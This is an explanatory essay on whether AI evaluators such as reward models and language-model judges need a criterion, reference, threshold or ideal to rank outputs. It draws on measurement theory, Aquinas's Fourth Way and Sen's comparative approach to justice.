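# Ranking outputs by comparison or against an explicit ideal: what an evaluator needs

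## What an evaluator does, and four things called a standard

Evaluating an AI system means judging whether an answer it produces is correct, whether it is better than another answer, and whether anyone should use it. People do some of this judging, and software does much of the rest. Developers use the verdicts to help decide how to train a system, which of its outputs to show users, and whether it is ready for release. People have long disagreed about whether an evaluator needs some idea of the best to call one thing better than another, or whether comparing the two side by side is enough.

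Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen, a painkiller, with warfarin, a blood thinner. Taking them together raises the risk of bleeding. The chatbot drafts four answers. Answer A explains the risk, tells the patient to speak to a doctor first, suggests asking about other painkillers and lists the warning signs of a bleed. Answer B explains the risk and sends the patient to a pharmacist. Answer C says to avoid the combination but gives no reason, and answer D says only to check with a pharmacist before taking both. A judge ranks them A, B, C, D.

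The judge could apparently rank the answers without knowing what a perfect one would look like. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, observes that people who could not write the ideal reply can often pick out the safer or more helpful of two. A nurse could put A above D without being able to compose A, but did need the idea that safety and usefulness are what count here. Someone who ranked the answers by brevity would have put D near the top. Both the perfect answer and the idea of what counts are called a "standard", and so are two other things.

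### Four meanings of "standard"

A *criterion* is the respect in which a judge compares things. When two children stand back to back, anyone can see which is taller without a measuring stick, a minimum height or a notion of the tallest possible child. The criterion is height. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, say that all measurement starts with an attribute for which it makes sense to ask which of two objects has more, or whether they have it equally. People can compare masses with a pan balance and loudness by listening.

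A *reference item* is a particular example that people compare other things with, and the best-known one is the metre bar. In the 1790s French scientists made a platinum bar intended to be one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. According to *Meter*, a history from the US measurement agency NIST, the bar was 0.2 millimetres too short because they had made errors about the curvature of the earth. It remained the standard anyway. A new prototype replaced it in 1889, and each member country of the metric convention received two copies with reports relating them to that prototype. Penzes's *Time Line for the Definition of the Meter* records that bar No. 27 served the United States until 1960. People could measure with these bars without defining a greatest possible length or deciding how long is long enough.

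In some AI evaluations, the standard is a fixed answer, called an anchor, which a judge compares with the answers of every system under test. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of anchor matters as much as the choice of judge, and recommends a mediocre anchor.

A *threshold* is the line between acceptable and unacceptable. If a typing test has a pass mark of forty words a minute, the examiner can apply it without knowing the fastest possible typing speed or having another typist there for comparison. For the patient's question, the threshold separates answers a clinic would be willing to send from those it would not.

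An *ideal* is a description or example of the best possible case. For purity in water, the ideal is water that contains nothing else. A chemist can describe this without having a perfectly pure sample, so an ideal does not require a reference item. It also does not set a threshold, since the description does not specify how much impurity is tolerable in a car battery or a hospital drip.

A metre bar, a pass mark and a pure sample each need a criterion, because they are useless until someone knows that they concern length, speed and purity respectively. They are otherwise independent of one another. They are easy to confuse because a single object can serve as more than one of them. For example, a judge may receive a "reference answer" to compare outputs with, and that answer may be the best anyone could write, the least that would be acceptable, or just one that somebody had available.

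### What different scales allow one to say

Judges often give numbers instead of ranks, so it matters how much of the arithmetic on those numbers applies to the things being judged. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the classification of scales that most people still use. It classifies a scale by how much its numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

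An *ordinal scale* gives only order. The Mohs scale, for example, numbers minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest) according to which materials scratch which. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well, so the step from 9 to 10 has no particular size. This limit comes from the scratch test, not from hardness itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention other hardness tests that allow a richer scale.

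An *interval scale* shows the order of items and the relative size of the gaps between them. On the Celsius scale, the gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30. But 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, because the zero point is set by convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

A *ratio scale* adds a natural zero. Length and mass have one, and so does age, an example from Luce and Suppes. People can choose to count age in years or months, but they cannot choose when a life starts, so it is meaningful to say that someone of forty is twice as old as someone of twenty.

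The four answers about warfarin show the difference. Suppose a judge scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Squaring the scores gives 16, 9, 4 and 1, which keeps the order but turns three equal gaps into gaps of 7, 5 and 3. If the judge's scores indicate only order, the second list is as good as the first, and the sizes of the gaps reflect only the choice of numbers. Adding ten to the original scores gives 14, 13, 12 and 11, which preserves the gaps, but A no longer has four times the score of D.

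| Statement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "A is better than B" | an ordinal scale |
| "A is much better than B, while C is only slightly better than D" | an interval scale |
| "A is twice as good as C" | a ratio scale |
| "A is good" (good enough to use) | a threshold, on any of these scales |

The last row differs from the others because the type of scale doesn't determine the answer. A builder can set a threshold on the Mohs scale by rejecting any floor tile that quartz will scratch, which requires only an order and a marked point. A natural zero doesn't supply a threshold. For example, knowing that the Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero doesn't help us decide whether a bedroom is warm enough.

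AI evaluations often report average scores, and averaging assumes that the steps between scores are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that going from 5 to 6 is the same increase as from 6 to 7. The same doubt applies to a judge's marks out of ten. Stevens held that averages over an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal. But he admitted that psychologists constantly took such averages and often learned something from them, and he saw no good purpose in a ban.

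### Reward models and language-model judges

Two kinds of software do most automatic judging. One is the language-model judge, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines as a language model instructed to score, rank or compare the outputs of other models, usually to approximate what people would prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats. In single scoring, which papers call pointwise or absolute scoring, the judge scores one output. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two. In the third format, the judge also gets a reference answer, which helps with factual questions where its own knowledge may be unreliable.

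A judge may be given only a minimal standard. In a single-scoring prompt from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge has to rate a response from 0 to 100, considering four criteria: helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. The prompt contains no sample answer or pass mark, and it doesn't describe an answer that would earn 100.

A reward model is a trained model that assigns a numerical score to an output. It is usually a language model whose last stage has been changed to produce a single score instead of predicting the next piece of text, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers commonly train it on pairs of responses in which somebody has marked the better one. They adjust the model until the preferred response tends to score higher, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in scores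 into a probability of being preferred. Nobody has to supply an absolute score. This is useful because, as Zhao points out, a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is better.

With this method, the criterion may never appear in writing. Zhao considers a pair of answers to a medical question, one cautious and open about uncertainty, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. The label records only that the rater preferred the cautious answer, not how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how they would judge two longer answers. Training has to infer all of that from many such labels, and where labels are sparse, the result is partly guesswork.

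Developers use these evaluators mainly in training, selection and testing. In training, the system learns to raise the reward model's score. In selection, the system generates several outputs and the evaluator keeps one. This method is called best-of-N sampling, and *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) used it with sixteen candidates per prompt. In testing, researchers use judges in place of human raters to compare whole systems. Evaluators need testing too, and *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports results for more than a hundred of them. On most of its questions, a reward model scores four responses and must give the preferred one the highest score, which is the same task as ranking A to D and looking only at the top.

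### Two batches with the same ranking

Suppose that each answer has a true quality, which no real evaluator can see, and that zero is the threshold for acceptability. The four answers about warfarin have qualities 4, 3, 2 and 1. They differ in usefulness, but a clinic could send any of them.

A second patient asks about taking sildenafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, with nitroglycerin, a heart medicine. Together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. This time all four drafts call the combination safe. The best advises sitting down if the patient feels dizzy, and the worst suggests a larger dose. From best to worst, their qualities are -1, -2, -3 and -4.

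| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch one | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Batch two | -1 | -2 | -3 | -4 |

Every quality in batch two is five lower than its counterpart in batch one. The ranking is the same and so are the gaps. Four answers make six pairs, and a judge who compares them pair by pair returns the same six verdicts for both batches. Asking the judge how large each gap is would not help, since the gaps match too. Yet every answer in the second batch is unacceptable. (The zero here is a threshold that someone chose, and not a natural zero. In batch one A lies twice as far above the line as C, which does not make it twice as good.)

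Reward models have a precise version of this weakness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the ranking nor the best-of-N choice. Training on pairs doesn't determine the constant, so a reward model might give both batches the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 and still pick the best answer in each. But suppose a developer pools all eight answers and keeps the top four as training data. Selecting by true quality would keep all of batch one, while selecting by the model's scores would keep A and B from each batch, including two answers from batch two that could put a patient in hospital.

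Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much this matters in practice on HelpSteer, a set of responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, they shifted the scores for each prompt by subtracting the average score of separately generated responses. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged. But when they kept the top 30 percent of the whole pool, the shift replaced between 23 and 50 percent of the selection, and average helpfulness fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. So the unshifted scores held some information about how good a prompt's answers were overall. The largest loss came from a model trained on pairwise preferences, even though such training doesn't guarantee that the scores will contain this information.

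Rho and Lee (2025) warn in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that best-of-N sampling may return the least bad of many bad options. They propose letting raters reject every response on offer, a choice known as the outside option. *ZeroPoint* (2026) argues, however, that fixing a zero cannot by itself improve the choice among options, and that it changes only comparisons with an absolute level, such as the decision to abstain. A judge with no zero can pick A from the second batch as well as anyone, but cannot tell the clinic to send none of them.

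Whether an evaluator needs a standard therefore depends on the task and on which of four things "standard" means: a criterion, a reference item, a threshold or an ideal. The tasks are choosing among answers, giving scores, checking that verdicts are consistent with one another, putting questions to a judge, writing a rubric, setting a pass mark and training a model. Each may need a different one of the four, or a combination.

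## The argument that "more" and "less" presuppose a maximum

Some philosophers have argued that every comparison needs an ideal. On their view, calling one thing better than another means saying it is closer to the best. A nurse who puts answer A above answer D would then be relying on a perfect answer, even if she could never write it. Plato, Thomas Aquinas and C. S. Lewis each gave a version of this argument.

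### Plato, Aquinas and Lewis

In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates discusses sticks and stones that look equal. The same pieces can look equal at one time and unequal at another, but equality itself is never unequal. Socrates concludes that the pieces fall short of equality, and that nobody could notice this without already knowing equality itself. People have used their senses since birth, so he thinks they must have known perfect equality before birth. He extends the point to the greater and the less, and to beauty, goodness and justice. Scholars still disagree about what "falling short" means here, according to *The Shortfall of Sticks and Stones*.

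Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian, uses a similar idea in the Fourth Way, the fourth of his five arguments for the existence of God. He observes that some things are more good, true or noble than others. He then claims that things have more or less of a quality according to how closely they resemble whatever has the most of it, as a thing is hotter the more closely it resembles the hottest thing. He infers that something is truest, best and noblest. He adds that the maximum of any kind causes everything else of that kind, as fire, which he took to be the hottest thing, causes heat in other things. He concludes that God is the cause of all goodness and being.

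The claim about comparison doesn't depend on the theology, and it still has defenders. The Thomistic Institute's online lesson *Can One Statement Be More True Than Another?* teaches that if things have a property to different degrees, that property must have a maximum degree.

Lewis (1952), in *Mere Christianity*, applied the idea to morality. Most people think that some moralities are better than others, and that Nazi morality is worse than Christian morality. Lewis says that anyone who thinks so is "measuring them both by a standard", which must be different from either. He calls this standard Real Morality, and says that some people's ideas get nearer to it than others'. In his analogy, your idea of New York can be truer than mine because New York is a real place. If "New York" meant only the town that each of us was imagining, neither idea could be truer.

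An evaluator would need different things under each of these versions. If Plato is right, judges must already know the ideal, though they may have forgotten that they know it. On Aquinas's account, the best thing has to exist, but a judge might not know of it. Lewis's argument requires a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though people may have only a rough idea of what it contains.

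### Whether "whiter" means "closer to pure white"

Sanford (1967), in *Degrees of Perfection, Argument for the Existence of God*, tests Aquinas's claim using colour. Bond paper, the kind people use for letters, is whiter than newsprint. If Aquinas is right, this means that its colour is closer to pure white than newsprint's is.

But "closer" is also a comparative. People use it in the same sense when no superlative such as pure white is involved, for instance when they say that bond paper is closer in colour to newsprint than newsprint is to lemons. So if "closer" also describes an approach to a maximum, that maximum must be perfect similarity, which is being exactly the same colour. The original sentence then means that the similarity between bond paper and pure white is closer to perfect similarity than the similarity between newsprint and pure white is. This still contains "closer", and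 each further attempt to remove it would bring in another maximum and another "closer", without end.

A defender of Aquinas can either accept that even the simplest remark about paper refers to infinitely many maxima, or stop the regress by admitting that "closer" has no maximum. Sanford shows that this exception would harm the defender's case, even if closeness is a relation between things and not a quality like whiteness, because anyone who has "closer" can define "whiter" without mentioning pure white.

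His definition starts with two samples, A and B, and the stipulation that B is whiter than A. B can be a fairly dark grey. Everything else comes from judgements of closeness:

- If a new sample is closer to A than B is, and closer to B than A is, it lies between them. It is whiter than A and less white than B.
- If it lies outside the pair and is closer to B, it is whiter than B.
- If it lies outside the pair and is closer to A, it is less white than A.

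Suppose A has a lightness of 60 and B a lightness of 80. The judge doesn't know these numbers and can only see which samples are closer together. A grey at 70 is 10 away from each, and A and B are 20 apart, so it lies between them. A grey at 95 is 35 from A and 15 from B, so it lies outside the pair on B's side and is whiter than B. By the same reasoning, a grey at 50 is less white than A.

The judge can also compare two new samples, say the grey at 70 and another at 75. The judge already knows that B is whiter than the grey at 70, so those two can serve as the new pair. They are 10 apart, and the grey at 75 is 5 away from each, so it lies between them and is whiter than the grey at 70. The judge needs no sample or description of pure white, and the method would work just as well if greys could get lighter without limit.

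The method needs the starting pair because judgements of closeness alone cannot show which end of the row is white. It also needs samples that differ in only one respect, because a yellow could be equally far from A and B without lying between them, and then the rules give no result. Within those limits, it resembles a method measurement theorists already use. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) explains that since 1901 mathematicians have worked out when ranking pairs by the size of their difference is enough to assign numbers to the items.

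Defining superlatives in terms of comparatives is much easier. The whitest paper is the one that no other paper surpasses in whiteness. But a clear definition doesn't guarantee that anything could fit it. Sanford's example is the greatest prime number. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) The number 11 is a greater prime than 7, and "the greatest prime" would be the prime that no other prime exceeds, but no such number exists. If there were a greatest prime, we could multiply together all the primes up to it and add 1. None of those primes would divide the result exactly, so it would have a prime factor greater than all of them.

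So people's confident comparisons are no evidence that a best possible thing could exist. Some qualities, such as the purity of gold, do have a maximum, but we know this because we can describe gold that contains only gold atoms, not because we can tell which of two rings is purer.

### The reply that only goodness, truth and being have a maximum

The primes would not have troubled Aquinas. He argued that nothing can be unlimited in size, so he presumably didn't think that "longer" refers to a greatest length. Sanford explains that Aquinas's argument needs the principle only for perfections that involve no imperfection. The traditional list of these includes being, unity, truth, goodness and nobility, but not whiteness, because a white thing must take up space, and anything that takes up space can break apart and so perish.

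This reply avoids the counterexamples but loses heat, the only example Aquinas offered, so the principle needs other support. Sanford doubts that it applies even to goodness, because a thing is good only as a member of some kind, and anyone who calls something good should be able to answer the question "A good what?" A good knife is sharp, for example, and a good lamp is bright. He argues that if "better" always refers to a maximum, then so must comparisons of sharpness, brightness and every other quality that makes things good, and the restricted principle would cover nearly everything the restriction was meant to exclude.

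That conclusion needs a small qualification. A reading lamp can be too bright, so its goodness might peak at a certain brightness even if brightness has no limit. But we have to study lamps to find out whether there is a peak, and the answer may be different for knives.

In *Twelve Questions About the "Fourth Way"*, Michael Augros, a follower of Aquinas, rejects the claim that "less" logically implies "most", since "less" is the counterpart of "more". One can know that one thing is less hot than another without knowing whether a hottest thing exists. He thinks Aquinas meant something more modest at this step. In a room full of people, someone must be the tallest (or several people must tie), even if nobody has measured them, but that person need not be as tall as a human being can be. On this reading, Aquinas moves from the best existing thing to the best possible thing only in the later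 step about causes.

Augros is wrong that even an infinite crowd would have a tallest member. If the heights were 1.9 metres, 1.99 metres, 1.999 metres and so on, everyone would be shorter than someone else. He is right about finite groups, but this kind of maximum is not an ideal. For example, the best of the four replies about sildenafil was still unacceptable.

In *The Fourth Way, remixed*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) gives up still more of the original argument to save part of it. He says heat is a counterexample to Aquinas's principle, since there is no maximum heat. He also grants that comparisons within a kind don't require a perfect specimen to exist. A sheep with four legs is a better sheep than one with three because of what sheep are. But he thinks a human has more good than a sparrow, and a worm more than a mushroom. What makes a worm a good worm doesn't settle how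 worms compare with mushrooms, so he proposes that we compare different kinds with God, who has every perfection. A sparrow, for example, comes nearer than a worm to being everywhere at once, because it moves faster.

Pruss is right that people who compare very different things often lack a shared criterion, but it is less clear that a perfect being supplies one. Suppose one animal is cleverer and another is faster. Each falls short of God in a different way, and we still need to know how to weigh speed against intelligence. Pruss doesn't claim that his solution is the only one, and he expects only a partial ordering, in which some pairs have no ranking.

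### Getting numbers from a ranking

Measurement theory offers a more direct test, because it specifies exactly what people must assume before they can assign numbers to things. If "more" presupposed a maximum, those assumptions should include one. Luce and Suppes start with the relation "has at least as much as" and ask for two properties. The relation must be transitive, meaning that if A has at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A has at least as much as C. It must also be connected, meaning that for any two items, at least one has at least as much as the other. A relation with both properties is called a *weak order*, "weak" because it allows ties.

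This is enough to define equality. Two items are equal if each has at least as much as the other. Someone can therefore check whether two sticks are equal in length by laying them side by side and seeing whether either extends past the other, without consulting a pattern of perfect equality.

Plato was right, however, that sticks can look equal without being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that physical comparisons reveal only approximate equality, which isn't transitive. Suppose the eye misses any difference below one millimetre, and three sticks measure 100, 100.6 and 101.2 millimetres. The middle stick looks equal to each of the others, but the longest is visibly longer than the shortest. We can discover from these three comparisons alone that some sticks that look equal are not, because the middle stick cannot be exactly equal to two sticks of different lengths.

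A weak order is also enough to produce numbers. Each of the four answers about warfarin, which the judge ranked A, B, C, D, can be scored by counting how many others it beats. The judge might then see a fifth answer, E, which covers everything in A and also includes a question about the patient's dose, and prefer it to the other four.

| Answer | Answers it beats at first | Score | Score after E arrives |
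|---|---|---|---|
| E | – | – | 4 |
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D | 2 | 2 |
| C | D | 1 | 1 |
| D | none | 0 | 0 |

The count always agrees with the ranking, for any finite number of items. If A beats B, then by transitivity A beats everything B beats, plus B itself, so A's count is at least one higher. Items that tie beat the same others, so they get the same count.

Nothing in this procedure refers to a best possible answer. The top score was 3 only because there were four answers, and adding E, which scored 4, didn't change the other scores. The judge didn't need to imagine E to rank the first four correctly, and an answer better than E could still appear. The scores carry very little information, though. If the fifth answer had ranked between B and C, A and B would each have gained a point without getting any better.

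To say how much better one thing is than another, people need something more, which for length is a unit. They can choose any rod as the unit and lay copies of it end to end. Luce and Suppes call the resulting series of one copy, two copies, three copies and so on a *standard sequence*, and the centimetre marks on a ruler are an example. The length of any other rod is the number of copies needed to match it. The theory assumes that enough copies will exceed any rod, so no rod is infinitely longer than another. It also assumes that any two rods can be joined end to end and that the result is longer than either one alone, so there can be no longest rod.

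In practice, nobody can keep joining rods forever. Narens and Luce mention that pan balances collapse and that rods need a flat surface to lie on, so later versions of the theory allow some combinations to be impossible. These versions also cover probability, which has a maximum because nothing is more likely than a certainty. Measurement theory therefore allows a maximum where the quantity being measured has one, but doesn't require one.

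An interval scale like Celsius needs two fixed points, which are reproducible conditions with agreed numbers, and a ratio scale needs a natural zero. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant came close to reversing Aquinas's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that we represent degrees of warmth or colour by imagining them fading to nothing. That would make the reference point the absence of the quality rather than its maximum.

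Aquinas was therefore right that some comparative claims need a third thing besides the two being compared. But only claims about amounts need it, and the third thing can be a unit or a pair of fixed points that people choose for convenience.

### How temperature became a number

Aquinas's own example was heat, so its history is a fair test of the argument. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells part of that history in *Inventing Temperature*. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), Chang asks in the book what had to happen before "how hot" could have a number.

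People could rank temperatures long before they could measure them. NIST's *Kelvin*, a history of the unit, describes a device that the Greek engineer Philo of Byzantium designed about 2,000 years ago, and an improved one that Galileo or the physician Santorio made around 1593. Such devices, called thermoscopes, had no degrees. *Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) describes a version in which a glass bulb full of air sits on top of a thin tube that stands in water. As the air warms, it pushes harder on the water, and the water level in the tube falls. An observer could see that one room was warmer than another, or that a patient had grown hotter since the morning, although changes in air pressure also moved the water.

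Makers then added marks, but each workshop chose its own. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained about this in 1693. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book, lists the fixed points people proposed in those years, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, the first night of frost, and the hottest water a person could bear to keep a hand in.

Several of these proposals would have worked, and the choice of numbers was even less constrained. According to NIST, the Danish astronomer Ole Rømer put 60 degrees between freezing salt water and boiling water, while Isaac Newton put 12 between freezing water and the heat of a healthy body. Anders Celsius originally set boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100, so hotter things got lower numbers, and others reversed the scale after he died. By 1754 someone had made a thermometer with eighteen scales side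 by side, which Machin says let its owner convert between them. None of these scales used the hottest possible thing as a reference point.

Scientists could not choose just any fixed point, because a fixed point is useful only if its temperature stays the same, and the temperature of boiling water turned out to vary. The Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air made water boil at a lower temperature. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water almost constantly to remove the air, and the water then didn't boil until 112.2°C. Others later heated water to 200°C without boiling it. The chemist Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam instead, because its temperature varied much less. This worked partly by luck, because ordinary air contains dust, and without dust steam can cool below its usual temperature without condensing.

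The NYU notes explain Chang's argument that a thermoscope is enough to check whether boiling water stays at one temperature, so nobody needs to have a thermometer already. If the liquid in the thermoscope returns to the same mark whenever water boils, the boiling point is steady, and this check doesn't require degrees. People first trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch, but later used them to correct it. Someone who puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, will feel the same water as cool with one hand and warm with the other, while the thermoscope gives a single reading.

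At each stage, then, people used a cruder way of ranking temperatures to build a better one, without having to start from a perfect measurement. They could even do without a natural zero until late, and that zero is a minimum, not the maximum the argument requires. The French physicist Guillaume Amontons suspected around 1700 that there might be a greatest possible cold, and later estimates put it between -240 and -273°C. Doctors could recognise a fever throughout the roughly 250 years between Galileo's thermoscope and the absolute scale that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published in 1848.

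Some rankings may never become quantities, however long people work at them. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, asks whether happiness surveys and depression scales could develop as thermometers did. He examines the objection that they face an obstacle better measuring methods would not remove. The same question arises about the helpfulness of an answer. A judge may be able to rank answers reliably even if helpfulness has no units.

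### What Lewis's argument shows

Lewis was right that comparing two moral codes requires something different from either. The two children standing back to back were compared by height, which is a property they share, not a third, very tall child. Suppose two moral codes agree on everything except that one lets people torture prisoners for fun. Someone who calls that code worse will have a reason, such as that it permits pointless suffering. That reason is a criterion that applies to both codes and belongs to neither, which is all Lewis's argument requires. The person who gives it may have no idea how a perfect morality would treat inheritance or lying to the dying.

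The comparison with New York suggests something stronger, because accuracy does have a maximum, an idea of the city that gets everything right. But a person can compare two ideas of the city without having a perfect one. If two maps are identical except that one puts Central Park in Brooklyn, anyone who knows where the park is can tell which map is better. The comparison also assumes that moral codes describe something, as maps do, which people who doubt that there is a Real Morality would deny.

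Lewis has a better point about independence. If right conduct meant only whatever each nation approves of, he says, no nation could be more correct than another. So if some moral codes really are better, the criterion cannot simply be the approval of whoever is judging. But a criterion can be independent in this way without having a maximum. People can be wrong about which of two ovens is hotter even though there is no highest temperature. Similarly, a nurse can be right or wrong that answer A is safer than answer D, whether or not there is a safest possible answer.

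## Choosing among the options at hand without knowing the best

Political philosophers have debated a practical version of the same question. People choosing between two policies often want to know which would make their society more just. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped most later work, began by asking what principles would govern a fully just society. The economist Amartya Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, replies that people can compare two societies without answering that question, and that answering it would not be enough to compare them.

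### Why Sen thinks an ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient

Nobody needs to know that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world to find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley, and someone can argue for a Picasso over a Dalí without describing the perfect picture. Sen thinks justice is similar. When he was writing, more than 40 million people in the United States had no medical insurance. He imagines the same country with everyone insured and all its other problems unchanged. That country would still be far from perfectly just, but more just than the real one.

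He also thinks an ideal would not be sufficient, because societies can fall short of it in different ways. Suppose one country censors its newspapers and another shuts poor children out of good schools. A perfectly just country would do neither, but knowing this doesn't tell us which of the two is further from perfection. To judge that, we have to decide how much each failing matters.

Sen points out that a long enough series of comparisons is sure to lead to the best option only if the list of options is finite, the ranking is transitive and every pair is ranked. He thinks some pairs have no ranking.

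### Choosing when no option is best

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes two kinds of option that people tend to confuse. An *optimal* option is at least as good as every other available option. A *maximal* option is one that no available option beats. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option is not optimal if it cannot be ranked against some other available option.

In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. A man called Ashraf can prevent only one of these. However hard he thinks, he may find no reason to rank either outcome above the other, or to call them equally bad. But he is sure that both are better than the destruction of the whole of Iraq.

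| Outcome | Is another outcome better? | Is it at least as good as both others? |
|---|---|---|
| Nineveh destroyed | No | No, because it has no ranking against the killings |
| A thousand people killed | No | No, because it has no ranking against the loss of Nineveh |
| All of Iraq destroyed | Yes, both are | No |

No outcome here is optimal, but two are maximal. Ashraf can reasonably accept either of these, and he has reason to reject the third. A finite list always contains at least one maximal option, as long as the rankings don't form a cycle. If you start with any option and keep moving to a better one, you can never return to an option you have left, so you eventually reach one that nothing beats.

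Being unable to rank two options is different from judging them equal. Suppose a judge has three drafts of an answer. P is thorough, Q is P with a few spelling mistakes, and R is short and clear. The judge cannot rank P against R. If P and R were equal, then Q, which is worse than P, would also be worse than R. But the judge may be unable to rank Q against R either, because a few spelling mistakes don't settle how thoroughness compares with brevity.

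An evaluator that compares options one pair at a time can go wrong when some pairs have no ranking. Suppose it compares P with R, finds no ranking and keeps R. It then compares R with Q, finds no ranking again and keeps Q. Each choice was reasonable by itself, but the evaluator has kept Q, the misspelt draft, after discarding P, the same draft without the mistakes. To be sure that a choice is maximal, the evaluator has to check it against everything on the list.

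Sometimes two options are unranked only because the chooser lacks the information or time to compare them. In an old story, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it cannot work out which is better. Sen thinks that one haystack probably was better, but that the ass should have eaten either one instead of starving while it tried to choose the best.

People can act together in politics without sharing an ideal. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted to abolish slavery. Sen imagines that Smith would have given markets a larger place in the society that followed than Wollstonecraft would have liked, but they didn't have to settle that before supporting abolition.

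### Whether the critics show a need for an ideal

Philosophers still debate whether an ideal provides a benchmark for judging which options are more just than others, and *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (Barrett, 2026), a survey of the dispute, starts with this question. Most objections to Sen show that people need some basis for comparison, but that basis is often a criterion rather than an ideal.

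Boot (2011), in *The Aim of a Theory of Justice*, accepts that knowing about Everest doesn't help anyone compare Mont Blanc with the Matterhorn. But the same criterion, height, determines both which mountain is the tallest and which of those two is taller. If the criterion were difficulty of climbing, K2 might rank first and the Matterhorn might rank above Mont Blanc. Justice involves several criteria, so people also need to know how to combine them. Rawls gives equal basic liberties priority over fair opportunity, and fair opportunity priority over the distribution of income and wealth. If one country has fairer schools and another has a fairer distribution of income, anyone who accepts Rawls's order can judge the country with fairer schools more just, although neither is ideal.

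Boot is right about this, but his argument supports criteria and an order of priority. He agrees that the ideal doesn't determine the comparisons, and says that the theory determines both. Some criteria don't determine an ideal. Height ranks every mountain, but Everest is only the tallest one that exists, and no mountain could be perfectly tall. Bénicourt (2010) points out in *Unlocatable Justice* that mountains are easy to compare because everyone already knows that height is what counts, whereas people disagree about what counts in justice.

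Such disagreements can leave a group without even a maximal option. Boot imagines three parties comparing three societies, one of which does most for people in need, one for total welfare and one for liberty. Party A ranks need first, then welfare, then liberty. Party B ranks liberty first, then need, then welfare, and party C ranks welfare first, then liberty, then need. Two of the three parties put need above welfare, two put welfare above liberty, and two put liberty above need, so each society loses a majority vote to another. This is a real difficulty for choosing by comparison, but giving each party an ideal would not help. Each already ranks all three societies and knows which it likes best, and the parties still need a way to combine their rankings.

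Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice*, objects that easy comparisons don't require a theory of any kind, since anyone can see that arbitrary arrests make a society less just. People want a theory for harder comparisons, such as whether a country that arrests some citizens arbitrarily is worse than one where many live in destitution. She also thinks that Sen misdescribes Rawls, whose principles don't pick out one perfect set of institutions. For example, fair opportunity might require affirmative action in a society with racial prejudice but rule it out in a society without any. If so, Rawls's principles are more like criteria that apply to many different societies than a picture of the best one.

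Valentini also describes a task that does require an ideal. If there is a point beyond which a society cannot become more just, reformers have an interest in knowing where it is so they can stop there. An editor revising an answer has the same interest in knowing when there is nothing left to improve. But neither needs to know this to choose between two options.

In *Comparative Assessments of Justice, Political Feasibility, and Ideal Theory*, Pablo Gilabert also finds the contrast between the two approaches unconvincing. He wants philosophers to keep developing ambitious theories, including theories of perfect justice, while thinking carefully about what is feasible. This is a reason to have ideals, but it doesn't show that people need one for every comparison.

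In *Ideal Justice and Rational Dissent*, Hinsch (2011) argues that anyone who chooses by a set of criteria has also described an ideal, which is whatever would fully meet those criteria, and that "better" means a closer match to it. He applies this even to the height of mountains, where it fails because no height fully meets the criterion of height. In a footnote, he concedes that criteria may sometimes settle a choice without determining an ideal.

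His argument about sequences of choices is stronger. Reformers who accept only immediate improvements may get stuck, like a hiker who only walks uphill and so stops at the first small peak. Robeyns (2010), in *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, gives an example on a scale where 100 is fully just. A society at 50 can move to 70 or to 55. From 70 it can later reach 80, but from 55 it can reach 95. If planners compare only the next step, they will choose 70 and miss the chance of 95.

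The planners can choose the better path by comparing 95 with 80. They would make the same choice if the scale had no top, so the example doesn't support Robeyns's conclusion that planners need an ideal to aim at. The hiker needs to know that there is a higher peak beyond the next valley, but that peak need not be the highest of all. Both examples show that people making a choice should look at where each step leads.

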